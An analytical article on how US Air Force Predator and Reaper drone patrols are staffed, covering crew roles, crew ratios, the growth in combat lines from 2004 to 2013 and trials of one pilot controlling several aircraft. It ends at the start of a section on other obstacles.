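# Staffing remotely piloted aircraft and the pressure to give each operator more vehicles

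## How a remotely piloted patrol works and who takes part

A crew on the ground flies a remotely piloted aircraft (RPA) through a data link. The two best-known armed types are the American MQ-1 Predator, which the US Air Force retired in 2018, and the larger American MQ-9 Reaper, which it still flies. A Reaper can stay in the air for up to a day and carries cameras, a targeting laser, guided bombs and Hellfire missiles. In 2026, American crews used it to find mobile missile launchers in the war with Iran, as Nieberg reported in *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base* (2026). A patrol requires many people on the ground at several sites. They come from more than 30 career fields, according to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, an article for the Air Force's own news service.

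Human control of lethal force requires people with time to exercise it, and such people are expensive and scarce. Governments have written rules on how much human judgment the use of force requires, but it is an open question whether tight budgets and staff shortages will reduce the supervision that people actually give.

### One mission, from briefing to landing

A mission begins with an order from a combatant commander, the officer in charge of US forces in a region. An air operations centre, the headquarters that runs air missions there, decides where the aircraft goes and what it does, and can change the task during the flight. At the squadron, an operations director makes sure enough qualified people are available to fly. An analyst briefs the crew on the terrain, the armed groups in the area, their habits and the possible targets. Weather staff check that the aircraft can fly safely,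 since these drones handle bad weather less well than fighters or airliners.

For most of the Reaper's service, two crews shared each flight. The launch and recovery element worked at an airfield near the area of operations. The mission control element sat in a ground control station (in effect a cockpit in a room), usually in the United States. The Air Force calls this division of labour remote split operations. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, it means that fewer people deploy overseas and that crews at one base can fly many aircraft. A local crew was necessary because signals sent by satellite arrive late. A pilot can manage a short delay while cruising at altitude but not while landing by hand, so the local crew used a direct radio link for manual take-offs and landings, as Munguia explains in *SLR*.

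Before launch, maintainers prepare the aircraft and arm its weapons. The aircraft may not take off with a known malfunction unless the distant crew that will take control accepts the fault. The local pilot starts the engine, taxis, takes off and climbs. The local crew switches on the aircraft's satellite terminal and passes control to the distant crew, along with details of the aircraft's configuration and any faults still open in its log. McGrogan and Schneider (2011), in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, call this transfer between two control stations a handover.

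The mission crew flies the aircraft to the area and starts to watch. Long stretches of the work are quiet. At least once an hour, the crew checks fuel, oil, electrical power, engine and data link. The pilot also has to update the emergency route, which the aircraft will follow by itself if the link fails, as weather, threats and terrain change.

A remotely piloted aircraft can stay in the air longer than one pilot can fly it, so pilots work in turns. In their study of the Predator, McGrogan and Schneider treated two and a half to three hours as a pilot's normal turn at the controls. A rested pilot then takes over the same seat, which they call a changeover. Under the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the flying manual for the Reaper, only one position may change at a time, so that somebody is always watching the aircraft. The outgoing crew member must pass on anything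 unusual from the flight so far, and the incoming pilot in command decides whether it is a safe time to change. When fuel runs low, the mission crew flies the aircraft back towards its base and hands it to the local crew for landing. Another aircraft must be ready to take its place by then.

The Air Force has recently automated takeoff and landing, which the distant crew supervises by satellite and can take over if needed. Maintainers at the airfield start the aircraft with a portable control station and pass control directly to that crew. The squadron that used to teach manual launch and landing flew its last such sorties on 22 May 2025, according to O'Shea in *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*. That October, it began flying whole combat missions, some of them 20 hours or longer. Nieberg reports that missions now need fewer airmen because of the automation. But the squadron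 became "a lot bigger", in the words of its director of operations, because it had replaced short training flights with round-the-clock patrols.

### What each person does

The pilot, usually an officer, controls the aircraft and commands the mission. In an Air Force description of Predator operations, McGrogan and Schneider counted 45 exchanges in which the pilot sends information and 39 in which the pilot receives it. The pilot uses an intercom, radios and several chat windows at once to communicate with air traffic control, weather staff, the air operations centre, other aircraft and the troops below.

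The sensor operator, an enlisted airman, sits beside the pilot, aims the cameras and works the targeting laser. During take-off and landing, the sensor operator also monitors the flight, calling out deviations from the planned path and, if necessary, telling the pilot to break off a landing.

The mission intelligence coordinator, also enlisted, links the pilot and sensor operator to the intelligence staff. The coordinator handles much of the communications traffic that would otherwise reach them directly, and passes on news of threats, weapons and weather during the flight. Sources disagree about whether the coordinator is part of the crew. GAO counts two people in an RPA aircrew, while McGrogan and Schneider count three, so any figure for "crews" needs a check on who it includes.

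The exploitation team works at yet another location. Its analysts watch the live video, interpret it and pass on what they find, which the military calls processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED). Someone's life may depend on how they interpret a few moving shapes on a screen. Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission* gives the example of distinguishing a woman holding a child from a man with a gun.

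Maintainers keep the aircraft, ground stations and communication links working. They arm each aircraft before a flight and make its weapons safe afterwards. Under the new launch method they also start the aircraft, but the maintenance rules of the U.S. Air Force (2023) forbid them to perform flight operations.

How many of these people must be present depends on what the aircraft is doing. Under the Air Force's flying manual, a single qualified pilot may operate the Reaper in quiet phases above 2,000 feet, with the sensor operator's seat empty. That seat must be filled in critical phases of flight, which include take-off and landing, handovers between control stations, any use of the laser, and an attack from the first manoeuvre until the weapon lands. Commanders may name particular pilots who can fill it in a critical phase, but when a crew fires a laser-guided weapon, a sensor operator,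 or someone training to be one, must run the laser.

### From finding a target to assessing a strike

American doctrine splits an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Armed drones are appealing partly because one aircraft can carry out all six.

Suppose the video shows two men unloading a long tube from a truck. First, the sensor operator or a distant analyst notices them. The crew then fixes the target by establishing exactly where the men are and, as far as it can, what the tube is. The sensor operator tracks the men by keeping the camera on them as they move. During targeting, people decide whether attacking the men would be lawful, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to anyone nearby. The next step, engaging, means firing the weapon. The crew and analysts then assess the result from the same video, and they may have to return to an earlier step if one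 of the men has driven off.

Before releasing a weapon, the crew must positively identify the target, receive clearance to engage and comply with the rules of engagement, which are the commander's instructions on when force is allowed. When the strike supports ground troops, a joint terminal attack controller, who directs air attacks from the ground, radios the aircraft and coordinates the attack with the crew. The master arm switch and the trigger stay off until the crew intends to fire. The pilot then announces that the weapons are armed and pulls the trigger. If the missile is laser-guided, the sensor operator keeps the laser spot on the target until impact, because the missile steers towards the reflected light. The crew's briefing covers the options for calling off or shifting an attack.

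The pilot fires and the sensor operator guides the weapon, but the authority to strike comes from outside the control station. Maintainers have no part in the decision. The mission intelligence coordinator and the exploitation team influence the strike without clearing it or carrying it out. Their reports about the tube and the men go into the identification on which everyone else relies. A force could therefore have a pilot fire every shot and still lose much of its checking if fewer analysts watched the video or the pilot had less time to listen to them.

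### Combat line, crew ratio and vehicles per operator

Arguments about staffing turn on three measures, and it is easy to take one for another.

A combat line, called a combat air patrol (CAP) in older documents, is one aircraft kept on station 24 hours a day, along with everything needed to keep it there. It is a measure of coverage and takes more than one airframe, since each aircraft has to land and another must relieve it. In GAO's definition, the presence over a region is "near-continuous" and includes the time spent flying to and from the target area, so a line provides slightly less than an unbroken view of one spot.

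The crew ratio is the number of crews, or of pilots, assigned to each combat line. It describes how many people take turns.

Vehicles per operator is the number of vehicles that one person controls or supervises at once. The Air Force uses the term multi-aircraft control (MAC) when one pilot controls two or more aircraft at the same time. McGrogan and Schneider call the number of aircraft per pilot the "MAC ratio", and a ratio of one is ordinary flying.

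For example, if each turn at the controls lasts three hours, one pilot's seat needs filling eight times a day.

| Arrangement | Combat lines | Pilots assigned | Pilots per line | Aircraft per pilot at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patrol | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Fewer pilots | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Two aircraft at once | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

In the ordinary patrol ten pilots serve one line, but each controls only one aircraft. Eight fly on a given day and two are free for training, leave or illness. With only eight pilots, the crew ratio is lower but the number of vehicles per operator stays the same. The aircraft still has a pilot's full attention at every moment, but the pilots fly every day of the week. In the third arrangement the pilots keep their days off, but each aircraft gets on average half of a pilot's attention.

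A service can save pilots by lowering the crew ratio or by giving each operator more vehicles, and a budget table showing only pilots per line would not reveal which it had chosen. The two measures have quite different effects on the supervision of force. A low crew ratio wears people down over months through fatigue and lost training, whereas a high number of vehicles per operator causes problems within minutes, when two aircraft need the same person at once.

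The number of vehicles per operator can rise for one job in the crew but not for the others. In the arrangement that McGrogan and Schneider analysed, one pilot controlled several Predators, but every aircraft kept its own sensor operator and mission intelligence coordinator. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* page now lists control of up to three Reapers by a single operator among the aircraft's capabilities. That figure describes what the equipment allows and does not indicate how many people support each aircraft or how often crews fly that way.

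## Why an aircraft without a crew needed so many people, 2004 to 2013

Official counts of the people behind one Predator or Reaper combat line run from about 170 to nearly 200. *Apples and Oranges*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the lower figure. *Top 10 RPA myths busted*, from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, gives the higher one and lists as a myth the idea that these aircraft need less manpower. The Global Hawk, a larger unarmed aircraft that watches wide areas from high altitude, takes about 260 people per line, some 160 of them imagery analysts. Major Richard Johnson, the Air Force spokesman who gave the Global Hawk figure, warned against comparing the two. A Global Hawk collects far more material for people to turn into intelligence.

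### Who the 200 people are

The fullest breakdown is The Guardian's 2015 graphic, *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area*. David Deptula, a retired general who ran Air Force intelligence and surveillance until 2010, used the same numbers on a briefing slide in *Consolidating the Revolution* (2017) and added a total for each site. The graphic is probably based on one of his briefings, so the two are best treated as a single piece of evidence.

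| Role | Mission control | Launch and recovery | Exploitation | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Mission intelligence coordinators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Maintainers | 8 | 55 | 14 | 77 |
| Video analysts | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Signals intelligence analysts | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Weapons and tactics staff | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Leadership and administration | 16 | 0 | 23 | 39 |
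| Sum of the roles | 54 | 63 | 95 | 212 |
| Total on Deptula's slide | 54 | 61 | 95 | about 200 |

The roles add up to 212 people, two more than the slide's own site totals. The discrepancy is at the airfield, probably because somebody revised the roles and didn't update the total. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 brief by Todd Harrison for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists three pilots and three sensor operators there instead of four of each. With the other 55 people at the airfield, that makes 61, which matches the slide's total for the site.

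Maintainers are the largest group, with more than a third of the posts. Pilots and sensor operators together hold only 28, or 13 per cent. The leadership posts are needed because somebody has to run the roster. In one squadron that the Air Force Reserve Command describes, a single director is responsible for weapons and tactics, scheduling, training, plans and the staff who check that each crew member is qualified for the flight.

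The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a different split in 2012. According to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*, the Board gave each Predator line 76 maintainers and 52 people in exploitation, with pilots and sensor operators below 15 per cent of the total. The two splits may well describe the same workforce. The table has 77 maintainers across the three sites, and its video analysts, signals analysts and mission intelligence coordinators add up to 52. Counting only those three groups as exploitation is a guess, but it would explain why one source has 95 people in exploitation and another has 52.

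The categories match less well for the Global Hawk. The Board counted 108 maintainers and 96 people in exploitation. Subtracting 160 analysts from the Air Force's total of 260 people leaves 100 for all other work, fewer than the Board's count of maintainers alone.

Most of the difference between 170 and 200 people seems to be in exploitation. Zenko's *The Coming Future of Autonomous Drones* (2012) put a Predator or Reaper line at 168 to 190 people, with roughly 30 per cent in mission control, 30 per cent in launch and recovery and 40 per cent in exploitation. Those shares give 50 to 57 people at each of the two flying sites, which is close to the later figures, and 67 to 76 in exploitation, compared with 95 in the graphic.

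Counts that leave out the analysts are much lower. CSIS counts 49 people in mission control and 59 in launch and recovery, or 108 for a line of four aircraft. Estimates based on squadron rosters can be as low as about 80 per line. StrategyPage (2007), a military news site and not a strong source for exact numbers, reported 400 to 500 people in a Predator squadron with at least 12 aircraft. Norton (2016) writes in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, that an active-duty squadron typically flies five lines, which would mean 80 to 100 people per line. But at four aircraft per line, 12 aircraft fill only three lines, and the same roster then gives 133 to 167 people per line. The roster also excludes the exploitation teams, who work in other units.

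### Ten pilots for one seat

A combat line flown around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. The Air Force's crew ratio was ten pilots to a line, so each would fly 876 hours if they shared the time equally. That is close to the figure Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave in Grand Forks Air Force Base's *AF rolls out details to improve RPA mission*. She said Predator and Reaper pilots flew up to 900 hours a year, while fighter pilots averaged 250. At the fighter pilots' rate, a line would need 35 pilots. Ten were enough only because each flew about three and a half times as much.

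The real load was heavier because aircraft also have to fly to and from the area they watch. Deptula (2009), arguing in the briefing *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047* for letting one pilot fly several aircraft, assumed that keeping 50 aircraft on station meant always having seven more in transit, so he added 70 pilots to the 500 needed for the 50. If the 500 had to cover the transit flights too, each would fly almost exactly 1,000 hours a year. In January 2015, James and General Mark Welsh, the chief of staff, said these pilots flew 900 to 1,100 hours a year, compared with 200 to 300 for pilots of crewed aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Help for the Crispy RPA Force*.

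Time at the controls is only part of a pilot's job. With turns of three hours, a line has 2,920 turns to fill each year, or 292 for each pilot in a full complement of ten. A pilot who flew one turn a day would have 73 days a year without flying, fewer than the 104 weekend days. Pilots therefore have to fly two turns on some days or give up days off, even before allowing for leave, illness and courses. Norton gives leave, days off, administrative duties and professional military education as the reasons the ratio has to be as high as ten. For the Global Hawk, the ratio was 15.

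The ratio of ten, which the Air Force set in 2008, was probably too low. GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014) found that the calculation had not covered all the tasks the units perform. Air Force officials agreed that the ratio was too low, but the service had not updated it, according to the news report *Air Force Criticized for Mismanaging Drone Program* (2014). According to the service's own guidance, low crew ratios reduce combat capability and make flying less safe. CSIS reports that crews spent nearly all their time on combat missions, which left little for training, military education or leave.

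The ratio also covers only the pilots who take turns on the line. The Air Force estimated that it needed up to 1,650 pilots and support personnel for the 65 lines it was then aiming for, or about 25 per line. That total cannot include the maintainers and analysts, who would number many thousands.

Reserve squadrons need more people for the same coverage because most of their members work part-time. Norton describes a typical reserve squadron as having three lines and 56 posts for each crew position, 41 of them part-time. That is nearly 19 pilots per line.

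### Why endurance adds people

Crews on the ground can relieve one another, so only fuel limits the length of a flight. Lieutenant Colonel Rob Perrin, a former navigator who returned to active duty to train as a Predator pilot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this is why a remotely piloted aircraft takes more people per sortie than a crewed one. A 20-hour flight needs seven three-hour turns at the controls, while a single-seat fighter needs one pilot and lands before that pilot is worn out.

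Remote split operations increased the number of people on duty. While the distant crew flew the mission, one pilot and one sensor operator stood by at the airfield in case the aircraft had to land early or a replacement had to take off. CSIS points out that this kept at least two pilots and two sensor operators on duty at all times for one aircraft on station.

StrategyPage put the average Predator sortie in a combat zone at 17 to 18 hours, so a continuous line needs about 500 launches and 500 landings a year. Somebody has to inspect, fuel and arm the aircraft for each flight. The Air Force could move the pilots to Nevada, but the maintainers have to be where the aircraft is, which is why they make up 55 of the 63 people at the airfield in the 2015 breakdown.

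The Defense Science Board blamed the need for so many people partly on the way the aircraft came into service. The Predator began as an experiment to show that a remotely operated aircraft could do useful work, and the military took it to war before designers had given much thought to which tasks a computer could handle. Troops then found uses for it that nobody had planned. According to the Board, such systems tend to fail when people use them in new ways, and the usual remedy is to add staff. On this account, a good part of the headcount resulted from haste, and later designs could have reduced it. The Board still wanted people to supervise operations and decide when to release weapons.

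### From 5 lines to 38

Deptula's 2009 briefing listed 5 Predator and Reaper lines in 2004, 8 in 2005, 11 in 2006, 18 in 2007, 33 in 2008 and 38 by July 2009. At 170 people per line, the workforce would have grown from 850 to about 6,500 in five years. At ten pilots per line, 50 of those people would have been pilots in 2004 and 380 in 2009.

Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, kept bringing the targets forward, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2008. The Pentagon's Joint Requirements Oversight Council had approved the original plan for 21 Predator lines by October 2009. In July 2007 the Air Force brought that date forward by a year at Gates's request. In September he asked for 18 lines by November, and in January 2008 he ordered 24 by 1 June, more than the Council had said the forces needed.

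To meet these dates, the Air Force put off upgrades to older equipment, used backup equipment, cut operational testing, called on reservists and brought back people who had flown the Predator before. It expected to keep this up only until early 2009, when the mobilisation of the Air National Guard had to end. The service lacked the end strength (the number of uniformed personnel it is allowed to have) to replace the Guard's people.

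Training could not keep up with demand. The Air Force had increased its output to 160 crews a year, kept some serving crews back to help teach the new ones, and planned to reach 240 in fiscal 2009. But growing from 18 lines to 33 would take 150 crews at ten per line. That would leave ten new crews a year to replace everyone who moved to another job, and many did because the early Predator pilots were on loan from crewed aircraft.

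In the study that accompanies his 2017 slides, Deptula writes that the Air Force, short of people, then moved instructors into combat flying. Each transfer added one combat pilot immediately but removed all the pilots that instructor would have trained in the following years. Deptula concludes that the move stunted the supply of new pilots.

In 2010 the Air Force set up a separate career field for drone pilots with its own training. Norton puts the cost of initial training at about $70,000 for a drone pilot and nearly $1.5 million for a fighter pilot. GAO found that the number of active-duty drone pilots more than tripled between 2008 and 2014. Deptula's slides show that the number of lines less than doubled, from 33 in 2008 to 62 in 2013. The faster growth in pilots suggests that crews were very short-staffed in 2008, though some of the new pilots must have taken over work from reservists.

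The shortage of people also affected what the Air Force counted as a line. Deptula writes that the service, under pressure to meet its targets, began to count single flights of less than 24 hours as well as round-the-clock relays of three or four aircraft. Flying hours from a later year support him. His slides show 60 lines in 2016, which would come to 525,600 hours if each ran continuously for all 8,760 hours of a year, yet CSIS found that the whole Predator and Reaper fleet flew 385,000 hours in fiscal 2017. The figure of 8,760 hours per line is therefore a ceiling, and the rise in lines overstates the rise in coverage. Pilots were logging around 900 hours each in those years, so many lines seem to have had fewer than ten pilots.

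Deptula thinks Secretary Gates was wrong to order more aircraft when commanders wanted video. A wide-area camera system called Gorgon Stare, which first flew on the Reaper in limited numbers in 2011, let one aircraft watch several places at once. The Army also had enough drones at home for more than 80 lines, because it assigned them to particular units and brought them back when those units came home. Deptula was an Air Force general in a long dispute with the Army over who should control such aircraft, so his account is not neutral. His remedy would also have helped with only part of the problem, because a camera that covers ten places reduces the need for pilots but produces ten times as much video. Deptula told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism for *Reaping the rewards* (2015) that the Air Force was already "drowning in data".

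### Comparison with crewed aircraft

A McClatchy newspaper report, which members of a pilots' forum quoted in the thread *Contractors, UAVs, and the future of war* (2012), said it took 168 people to keep a Predator up for 24 hours, 300 for a Global Hawk and fewer than 100 for an F-16 mission. This comparison overstates how many more people the drones needed, because an F-16 mission lasts only a few hours and keeping an F-16 overhead for 24 hours would take many missions.

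Norton makes a fairer comparison, between the aircrew of one line and the crew of a large aircraft. One line has ten pilots and ten sensor operators. An AC-130H gunship carries a crew of 14, and the E-8C, a radar aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground, carries between 21 and 34. So a drone that flies all day, every day, has about as many aircrew as one large aircraft that flies for part of a day.

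Staffing also looks similar for whole squadrons of crewed and remotely piloted aircraft. The Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2016) compares notional squadrons of 12 aircraft each. CSIS reads the office's estimates as placing the Reaper at the low end of the range for bombers, fighters and transport aircraft, and the Global Hawk in the middle. The estimates count military personnel, including overhead, but not the civilians and contractors who work on either kind of aircraft.

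CSIS also found that personnel costs per aircraft were about the same for a Predator as for an F-16, and about the same for a Reaper as for an F-22. Per flying hour, both remotely piloted aircraft were considerably cheaper because they flew so much. The Predator peaked at more than 1,300 hours a year per aircraft and the Reaper at nearly 1,500, while most crewed surveillance aircraft flew 400 to 800. A remotely piloted aircraft takes more people per sortie than a fighter, roughly as many per aircraft, and fewer per flying hour.

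All these squadron and cost figures leave out the exploitation teams, and CSIS argues that they should. The number of analysts depends on how much the sensors collect, so a crewed aircraft carrying the same cameras over the same places for the same number of hours would need just as many people to watch the video. Without the analysts, a Predator or Reaper line needs 108 to 117 people and a Global Hawk line about 100. The Global Hawk then no longer appears to need more staff than the smaller aircraft, and much of the case that "unmanned" aircraft need unusually many people disappears.

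General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper, helped pay for the CSIS brief, but its argument is sound as a comparison between two ways of doing the same job. It describes what happened less well, because no crewed fleet was going to fly those hours. By fiscal 2017 Predators and Reapers were flying about six times as many hours as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft combined. The new aircraft did not replace the old ones either. The U-2, a crewed spy plane that does much the same work as the Global Hawk, kept flying 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year while the Global Hawk fleet rose past 32,000. An air force that buys an aircraft that can film all day will collect much more video and will have to recruit analysts for it, even if they are charged to the intelligence budget.

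Any count of the people who check a strike has to include the analysts. With 30 video analysts per line, seven or eight are watching at any one time. Analysts told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that they worked 12-hour shifts, so keeping one chair filled around the clock takes 730 shifts a year. Someone who works every other day covers about 182 of those, so each chair needs four people.

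An analyst at Hurlburt Field in Florida, one of the minority who worked for contractors, told the Bureau that teams there supporting special operations were smaller, with three or four people. One watched the video, another decided which observations to type into the chat channel that the drone's crew read, and a third checked the images against maps and other data. Anyone who needed to use the bathroom had to persuade a colleague to take over their screen.

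## One pilot for four Predators, 2005 to 2011

In September 2005 the Air Force tested a multi-aircraft control (MAC) station from which one pilot could fly four Predators at once. Testers flew two aircraft from it over southern Nevada on 12 and 13 September and four on the next two days, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. If MAC worked in combat, the Air Force could open new combat lines without finding ten more pilots for each.

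### How one pilot handled four aircraft

An ordinary Predator control station served one aircraft. The new station let one pilot attack a target with one Predator while three others circled nearby on standby. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator, who kept filming no matter what the pilot was doing. In the version that McGrogan and Schneider analysed, each aircraft also had its own mission intelligence coordinator. Four Predators would ordinarily need 12 people on duty, four in each job. With one pilot they would need nine, which is three quarters fewer pilots but only a quarter fewer people overall.

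The three waiting aircraft had to fly for a while without manual control. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) lists three ways to fly a Predator: by hand, semi-autonomously under a pilot's supervision, or along a pre-programmed route. Presumably the pilot flew the attacking aircraft by hand and left the others in one of the automatic modes. Those modes are good enough for circling a building but much less useful for following a car through a town, when the pilot has to keep changing course to hold the car in view. Consistent with this, Dumboski (2006), in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, describes the three other aircraft as flying near "static targets".

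Lieutenant Colonel Steven Tanner, who commanded the test unit, said his staff had spent six months on training and safety plans before the first four-aircraft flights. He said the pilots were impressed, and he expected the system to concentrate Predator firepower in a fast-moving battle. But he spoke before the operational evaluation, which was due to end that November, and the announcement includes no measurements of how well the pilots coped.

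The system entered service in March 2006, when the 15th Reconnaissance Squadron first used it on a combat sortie, in support of the war in Iraq. The crews learned on real missions, beginning with one and two aircraft. They had reached three by July and expected to reach four by January 2007. Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Gates, the squadron's director of operations, told Dumboski that the squadron could now fly more sorties per pilot and more per control station, which mattered because it could have only a limited number of stations.

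### From extra firepower to fewer pilots

In its flight plan of May 2009, the Air Force proposed a different use for multi-aircraft control. One pilot and four sensor operators would control up to four aircraft, but only during "benign operations", meaning transit and quiet surveillance. The plan set a goal of 50 Predator and Reaper lines by 2011, and the service was already about 100 pilots short for its medium and large drones. An aircraft could spend several hours a day flying between its airfield and the area it watched, and a pilot had to be on duty throughout. The Air Force estimated that the change could cut the operators needed for transit by up to 40 per cent and leave spare capacity for a surge.

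In 2005, having one pilot control four aircraft was attractive because the pilot could attack with one while the other three waited. In 2009, the planners proposed doing this when nobody expected an attack.

U.S. Air Force planners also saw it as the first stage of a much longer programme. In the last stage, between 2025 and 2047, a few operators would direct swarms of aircraft, and the chart of technologies included automatic target engagement. The planners said political and military leaders would first have to settle the legal and ethical questions about letting machines make lethal decisions. People would still be able to override the system or change its level of autonomy during a mission.

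General Norton Schwartz, the chief of staff, had signed the plan. At a CSIS forum the same month, he called one crew per Predator "a very Neanderthal way of operating" and said that running several from one station with one crew was "achievable", according to an *Air Force Times* story that SatNews republished. The Air Force was still using one crew per Predator at the time, more than three years after the first combat sortie with the new station. *USAF chief outlines UAVs’ manpower needs* (AIN, 2010) reports that he told a conference in Dubai in November that the aircraft were "very manpower-intensive" and that the service was struggling to staff the 50 lines it was approaching.

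### The savings table

Deptula and Colonel Eric Mathewson, who led the Air Force's task force on unmanned aircraft, gave the most explicit estimate of what the service stood to gain in a July 2009 briefing. They began with an analogy to ports, where a conventional harbour used four operators per crane and an automated one used a single operator for six cranes, a 24-fold improvement. They then compared three ways of staffing 50 Reaper lines. The last two rows below are recalculated from their figures, at the usual ten pilots per seat.

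| | Existing system | Multi-aircraft control | Multi-aircraft control, half the lines automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2011 | 2012 | To be decided |
| Pilots for aircraft on station | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Pilots for aircraft in transit | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilots monitoring automated missions | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total pilots | 570 | 250 | 150 |
| Saving as printed | – | 56% | 64% |
| Saving recalculated | – | 56% | 74% |
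| Pilots on duty at any moment | 57 | 25 | 15 |

In the second arrangement, each control station handles two combat lines and has room for an aircraft in transit, plus some surge capacity. Each station has ten pilots, or five per line. Aircraft in transit need no pilots of their own because they use the stations' spare capacity. The arrangement saves 320 pilots, 250 by halving the crew ratio and 70 by not assigning separate pilots to aircraft in transit.

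The first percentage is right, since 320 is 56 per cent of 570. The second should be 74 per cent, not 64, because going from 570 pilots to 150 saves 420. A saving of 64 per cent would leave about 205 pilots, so the printed figure may be left over from an earlier draft. The mistake made the proposal look less attractive than the briefers' own numbers did.

A note on the slide gives a limit of four aircraft per pilot, but the 2012 saving requires fewer. With 57 aircraft in the air and 25 pilots on duty, each pilot would control an average of 2.3. At ten pilots to a seat, the 25 monitors in the last column could keep only two and a half seats filled around the clock. Each monitor on duty would be watching ten automated aircraft, more than twice the limit given for multi-aircraft control.

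The table also includes no spare pilots for aircraft that suddenly need one to themselves. McGrogan and Schneider allowed for this in a simulation. Each simulated pilot could fly several aircraft on quiet missions but only one when a mission became eventful. In a representative run, allowing each pilot up to two aircraft reduced the number of pilots needed by 45 per cent, up to three by 60 per cent and up to four by 67 per cent. Simple division would give reductions of 50, 67 and 75 per cent.

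Most of the benefit therefore comes from the second aircraft, and the fourth adds only seven percentage points. These estimates are generous because the simulation placed no limit on workload. A separate workload model in the same thesis predicted that a pilot with four aircraft would be overloaded part of the time even on quiet missions.

### Three per cent of a combat line

Cutting the crew ratio from ten pilots per line to five removes five of about 170 people, a saving of 3 per cent, or 2.5 per cent if the line has 200 people. Counting the transit pilots raises the saving to 6.4 people per line, still under 4 per cent, and automating half the lines would bring it to about 5 per cent.

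The flight plan's forecast for the whole workforce leads to a similar conclusion. The U.S. Air Force expected to need about 1,650 pilots, 1,440 sensor operators, 900 mission intelligence coordinators, 5,300 people in exploitation and 5,500 maintainers for its medium and large drones, including the Global Hawk. The 320 pilots in the savings table are about 2 per cent of that total of 14,790 people.

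Multi-aircraft control could therefore do little to reduce the total headcount. The better argument for it was that pilots were the bottleneck. Halving the crew ratio on 50 lines would free 250 pilots, enough to fly another 50 lines at five pilots each. But each new line would also need about 160 other people, or 8,000 for all 50. The Air Force was short of these people too, and the planners wrote that it was hard to find and train enough analysts while operations were surging.

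The small percentage also understates the change inside the control station. Sensor operators, coordinators and analysts would all stay, so the whole reduction would come from the pilots. A line could keep 97 per cent of its people while each aircraft lost half of its pilot's attention.

### Why the Air Force did not adopt it

General Atomics demonstrated a new multi-aircraft system in August 2019. Darren Moe, a director at the company, told Jane's that it had developed an earlier one "several years ago but it was not adopted" (Host 2019). His account seems to conflict with Deptula (2017), who wrote that the four-Predator system had operated successfully over Iraq and Afghanistan for several years. The 2009 flight plan also mentions "thousands of combat hours" of multi-aircraft control.

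The accounts are consistent if the Air Force used the system on a small scale and never made it standard. Thousands of hours would be a small share of this fleet's flying. The 18 lines of 2007 and 33 lines of 2008 would total almost 450,000 hours if all of them had run without a break, so even 10,000 hours with the new station would be only a few per cent. Aviation Week's *Tasking Tools Break “One Crew, One UAV” Paradigm* says the Air Force had one ground station that could control up to four Predators but seldom used it operationally. Deptula also claimed that the system helped the number of lines grow rapidly, which is hard to reconcile with so little use.

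#### The documented reason

Deptula writes that the Air Force dropped the concept because a single operator could attack with only one of the four aircraft at a time. As a former Air Force intelligence chief who favoured the idea, he was well placed to know and had no obvious motive to invent an objection. But he was writing years later, and the Air Force already knew about the limitation in 2005, when it described the system in exactly those terms.

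The limitation probably mattered little before 2010, when fewer than 2 per cent of Predator and Reaper sorties used a weapon, according to the Mitchell Institute (2021), the air-power think tank where Deptula became dean. If four aircraft each had an independent 2 per cent chance of firing during a sortie, two or more would fire about one time in 430. Even then, the attacks would rarely fall within the same few minutes, because flights lasted most of a day. By the first half of 2017, 31 per cent of Reaper sorties included a strike. At that rate, again assuming independence, at least two aircraft in a group of four would fire more than a third of the time.

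The real risk was higher than this because attacks aren't independent. Ground troops in a serious fight may need several aircraft at once, and Tanner had recommended the system for just that kind of battle. An attack by one aircraft also occupies the pilot of the other three. If the second Predator's sensor operator is watching a man who then drives off, the operator can turn the camera but cannot fly the aircraft after him.

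The objection seems to overstate how often two aircraft would have needed to fire at once before 2010, but it reflects much better what commanders wanted from an armed drone. Under multi-aircraft control, three of the four aircraft could attack what they had found only if the pilot was free. General Atomics seems to have taken the problem seriously, since its 2019 system could hand an aircraft to a dedicated crew for a strike or a busier surveillance mission (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2019).

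The Global Hawk is unarmed, and Deptula writes that its equipment lets one pilot control three aircraft. He quotes a Global Hawk pilot as saying, "The jet has it and we've paid for it." The remark sounds like a complaint that the Air Force was not using the capability. If so, something besides weapons was also limiting multi-aircraft control.

#### Other obstacles

Several other difficulties are on record, although none of the people who described them named it as the cause of the decision.

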